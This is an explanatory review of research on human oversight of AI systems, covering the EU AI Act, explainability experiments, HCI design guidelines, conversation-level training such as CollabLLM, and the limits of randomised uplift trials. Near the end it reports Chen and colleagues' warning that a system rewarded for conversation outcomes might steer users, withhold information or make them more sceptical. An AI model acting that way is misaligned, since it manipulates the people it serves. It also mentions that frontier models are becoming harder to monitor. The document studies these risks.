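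A later meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People using generative AI produced work that was more creative than that of people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less varied (g = −0.86). This comparison doesn't show whether the people using AI improved on what it would have produced by itself.

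### Laws that rely on a person watching

Lawmakers often assume that a person can supervise an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

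These duties require more than having a person present. But people can be aware of a bias and still fail to overcome it, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. A system could have a clear display and a stop button, and its overseers could still approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and the people assigned to catch the mistakes then get blamed for them. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works,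 and submit both to public review.

Green's proposal would create demand for research on people, even though he is sceptical of how well they can oversee algorithms. An agency could insert known errors into the work its overseers check and count how many they caught. If they caught one in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, the agency would need some other protection. Green's evidence came from earlier algorithms that advised officials on single decisions, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps is hardly easier to oversee.

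Anthropic also opposes rules that would make people approve every action, which it says would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. This position suits Anthropic's business, but the company's data on approvals support it. The standard it proposes is harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily check that an approval prompt appeared but needs a test with people to find out whether they could have intervened successfully.

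On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. "Control" could mean anything from a programmer approving a command to a government halting the training of a model. The evidence on permission prompts is a reason to doubt that programmers do the former well, but it doesn't show whether officials with more time and better information would do well at deciding when to halt training. That information may become harder to get, since AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

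## Can human-computer interaction research give developers results they can use?

Developers may accept that people affect how well an AI system works but still doubt that HCI researchers can tell them what to build. HCI studies are slow and often small, and developers have usually replaced the model by the time the results appear. HCI researchers can answer that their experiments have already overturned some confident beliefs about what helps users. They most often cite explainable AI as an example.

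### Explanations that didn't help

Explainability researchers designed many of their methods assuming that people who can see why a system gave an answer will know when to trust it. For instance, a program that sorts product reviews might highlight the words that led it to label a review positive. Few of them tested their methods on users, so the assumption went largely unchecked.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how a model's interpretability affects the people who use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same flats and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw how much weight it gave to each feature,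 such as floor area.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though copying it would have improved their estimates for ordinary flats. The model's price for the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, was much too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

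The second experiment had the same results with prices cut to a tenth, which suggests that New York's unusual prices weren't to blame. In the third, participants priced every flat before they saw the model, and the researchers measured how far the model then moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People adjusted their estimates about as much in response to the simple, visible model as to the complex, hidden one. This time, people who saw how the model worked were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, a message warned some participants that a flat had an unusual layout, and the harm from seeing how the model worked essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues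 suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself.

The researchers tested one kind of model on laypeople, and experts may get more from seeing inside a system. The researchers themselves did, since they chose the flat with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one nutrition study, people were right 46 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, an explanation would look helpful even if it merely persuaded them to agree with the AI.

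They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 in each group after screening. For the reviews, workers earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right. Copying the AI, which was right 84 per cent of the time, wasn't enough to earn the extra bonus. The results for beer reviews were typical:

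| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants still liked the explanations, so a developer who relied on users' opinions would have kept them. Among those judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw the best-liked version, with explanations written by a person, called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

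### Making people check

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's seems to work better than explaining the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations with three designs that made people either decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. Their 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, but gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped most.

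Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations so often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

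A developer can act on this by having a chatbot link to the sentence it relied on, which lets a reader check a claim in seconds. Three paragraphs of reasoning may take longer to check than the question took to answer. Designs that force people to think are harder to sell because users dislike them. Anthropic moved away from such designs when it stopped Claude Code from asking users to approve each action.

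### Advice for people who build agents

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, is the best-known attempt to turn HCI findings into advice for developers. The team collected more than 150 recommendations from research papers, industry and the press, merged those that overlapped, and tried the resulting list on real products themselves. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline being followed or broken in 20 popular products, including navigation apps and voice assistants. The team revised the unclear guidelines, which left a final list of 18.

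Three of them apply readily to a coding agent such as Claude Code:

- "Make clear what the system can do." The agent could tell new users that it may be able to read files they have kept out of a project's shared record. That would correct the false belief about passwords in Sanchez and colleagues' example.
- "Scope services when in doubt." An agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask or do less. Claude Code already does some of this, since its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches.
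- "Notify users about changes." When Anthropic made auto mode the default, people used to approving each step needed to know that the agent would no longer ask.

The practitioners' study showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but it didn't test whether users do better with a product that follows them. The guidelines also leave the hardest decisions to the designer. An agent that asks whenever it has a doubt will wear its user out, and the guidelines don't specify how much doubt justifies a question. Horvitz's threshold does, if the designer can estimate the probabilities and utilities.

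Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, offer five principles for agents. They explain them with an agent that books a flight to a conference:

| Principle | What it means for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Specification | It checks what "affordable and convenient" means before it searches |
| Process | It finds that the company's payment account has expired and asks before it charges the user's own card |
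| Evaluation | It reports that the flight lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline, not just that it has booked a seat |
| Adaptation | It asks whether to keep a one-off preference for future trips |
| Recalibration | It says that it hasn't saved a preference, so that the user doesn't rely on a memory it lacks |

*SPEAR* is a position paper, and Long and Chilton report no trial of an agent built this way. But a developer could turn the payment example into an automatic test by giving an agent an expired account and a saved personal card, then counting how often it asks before using the card.

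The last principle draws on bidirectional alignment, the idea that alignment includes how people adapt to AI as well as how AI adapts to people. Hua Shen and colleagues set out this idea in a 2024 review of the research. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) report in a workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, that an earlier workshop on the subject drew more than 100 submissions and that a session at CHI filled its room. The organisers of the proposed workshop include staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

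Leading developers' interest in how people adapt to AI is encouraging for HCI researchers, but the idea of adaptation is too broad to guide a design by itself, because people adapt to every technology, sometimes badly. Long and Chilton make it more precise by counting a change in the user as an improvement only if the user's expectations move closer to what the system can do. Researchers can measure that with the calibration methods they already use for mental models.

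### Changing the feedback

HCI researchers can also improve the judgements that developers train models on. A rater's choice depends partly on what the rater's screen shows, which the preference formula behind RLHF leaves out. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, identifies five points where the design of a rating tool can change the feedback: which outputs it selects, how it transforms them for display, how the rater can explore the display, how the rater analyses and compares the outputs, and what form the final judgement takes.

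The form of the judgement can make a large difference to cost. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers at once instead of comparing two. Ranking K answers gives

K × (K − 1) / 2

comparisons, so one ranking of nine answers supplies 36. These comparisons are worth less than 36 separate ones, because a rater who misreads one answer may get all eight comparisons involving it wrong. OpenAI trained on each ranking as a single batch to limit the problem.

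A tool called DxHF uses a language model to break two long answers into separate claims, fade the less relevant ones and draw lines between claims on the same point. The rater can then compare what each answer says about a drug's side effects, for example, without searching through both texts. If the language model drops a false claim, the rater may miss it, though they can switch back to the full text. Another tool, IGC, groups the movements of a simulated robot by similarity, so a rater can compare whole groups at once.

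Shi, who helped build both tools, compares the designs of six rating interfaces but not the accuracy of the feedback they produce. Developers can therefore use the comparison to see what they could change, but not to decide which changes are worth making.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) went further by changing what training rewards. Standard RLHF rewards each reply separately, so a model learns to answer immediately even when asking the user a question first would save time later. The paper cites Amershi and colleagues' guidelines as part of its evidence that people often begin with unclear requests.

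Their method scores a reply by what is likely to follow. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and the reply earns the average score of those continuations:

score of a conversation = task success − length penalty + rated interactivity

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter about a deposit. If the model drafts the letter immediately, the tenant has to correct it twice, and the average continuation of the conversation scores 0.5 for success, loses 0.4 for length and gains 0.4 for interactivity, a total of 0.5. If the model first asks where the tenant lives, the average continuation scores 0.8 for success, loses 0.2 for length and gains 0.6 for interactivity, a total of 1.2. Training then favours the question, even if a rater who saw only the next reply would have preferred the draft.

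Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Simulated users tested both:

| Task and measure | Prompted to ask questions | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a target text | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement of 18.5 per cent is correct in relative terms, but it amounts to two to four points per task. The trained model still failed five out of six maths problems. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, so training was better than a simple instruction, but not by much.

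The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote documents with one of the models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time. Flattery could explain the higher satisfaction, but it is unlikely to have saved time. This work is probably the closest HCI has come to giving developers something they can use directly. Researchers who had watched users identified the problem, and machine-learning researchers turned that finding into a general training method that needs no people until the final check.

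Rewarding a system for how a conversation turns out also gives it an incentive to steer the person in it, which is an old worry. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on human-AI workflows, warn that such a system might withhold information or make users more sceptical in order to improve later results. They take this as a reason for more study, but a developer could equally take it as a reason to reward single replies instead.

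### Slow studies of changing models

HCI researchers are frank about the weaknesses of their studies. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers about language models from the CHI conferences of 2020 to 2024. In 91 per cent of them, the researchers admitted limits to the validity of their work, such as too few participants or a sample of English-speaking students.

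Honest researchers in any field list limitations, so that isn't damning. A more serious problem is that other researchers would struggle to repeat those studies. Of the papers, 85 per cent used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models, which can change without notice, and 40 per cent of those that involved prompting a model didn't include the prompts. Some teams wrote that replacing the model in their system with a better one might remove the system's faults. Pang and colleagues object that this may leave the model's developer to make sure the findings hold.

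Randomised trials have similar problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, all of whom had run trials of how access to AI changes people's performance. Such trials cover both productivity and danger, for instance whether a chatbot helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon. One expert's team was designing a cybersecurity study when the model they planned to use began refusing more requests. If that happens partway through a trial, some participants will have used a different system from the others.

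The experts also found it hard to keep the control group away from AI, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how they perform. When reviewers ask how a newer model would do, the researchers have to recruit new participants.

The median trial had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, but less chance of detecting a smaller one. The gain from the Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone was 0.26 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size with the same reliability, researchers would need about 460 people, or more if they assigned whole classes instead of individuals. A trial of 110 people that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless or harmless.

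Some samples are far smaller. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. They were faster with the agent, but all five were co-authors of the study and knew when they had its help. They published detailed session logs, which let others look for bias but don't remove it.

HCI researchers also measure things that are hard to define, such as trust, which can mean a belief that a partner is competent, well-meaning or honest. According to Chen and colleagues, people hand over work mainly because they think a partner is competent, while beliefs about honesty and goodwill affect what they are willing to share. A developer who reads only that "trust rose" can't tell which of these beliefs changed. What people say may also differ from what they do. In the first experiment on the prices of flats, people said they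 were more confident in the simple, visible model, but they followed it no more closely.

Safety researchers have the same difficulty with "uplift", their usual word for what these trials measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity researchers want to estimate. The remedy in both cases is to name a behaviour, such as the share of wrong answers people accept.

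### What can outlast a model

HCI researchers reply that a good theory still applies when the model changes. Norman described the gulf of evaluation in 1986 using the example of a refrigerator, and Long and Chilton use the same concept forty years later to explain why "Your flight is confirmed" is poor feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of why people check an AI's answers should also apply to new models, because it depends on the effort of checking rather than on how the system works.

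But theories like these are scarce. Only 5 per cent of the CHI papers that Pang and colleagues read made a theoretical contribution, while nearly all reported new observations. In September 2025 Chen and colleagues held a workshop for 70 researchers, split about evenly between machine learning and the social sciences. The barrier these researchers named most often was too little theory of how people and AI interact. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but most recent work at CHI doesn't yet support it.

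Shared tools and standards could make studies faster. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed want common libraries of tasks, agreed control conditions, and a guarantee from developers that a model won't change during a study. One expert pointed out that companies often release products in stages because they can't supply everyone at once. If companies chose at random who got a product first, researchers could compare early users with those still waiting, at little extra cost.

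Recruitment is already quick for some studies. Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* advertises more than 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries. Such a pool is useful for judging chatbot answers, but less useful for finding specialists such as surgeons. Studying a fixed version of a model makes the result trustworthy, but people may have stopped using that model.

It is hard to find people who will work without AI. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing users of one model with users of its successor. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests this design, and METR used it to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Fable 5. The design measures what the new model adds, which is often what a developer most wants to know, but it doesn't measure what people could do without AI.

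Some researchers would give up on precise measurement for now. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a team tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that statistical power was the wrong goal for such studies. They recommend combining observations with measurements to describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. They think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

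Close observation is good for finding mechanisms, as Bean and colleagues showed by reading 30 conversations from the Oxford trial. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model. Several leading developers have promised to act when a model's risk passes a set threshold, and they can't tell whether it has from a detailed description of five volunteers in a laboratory.
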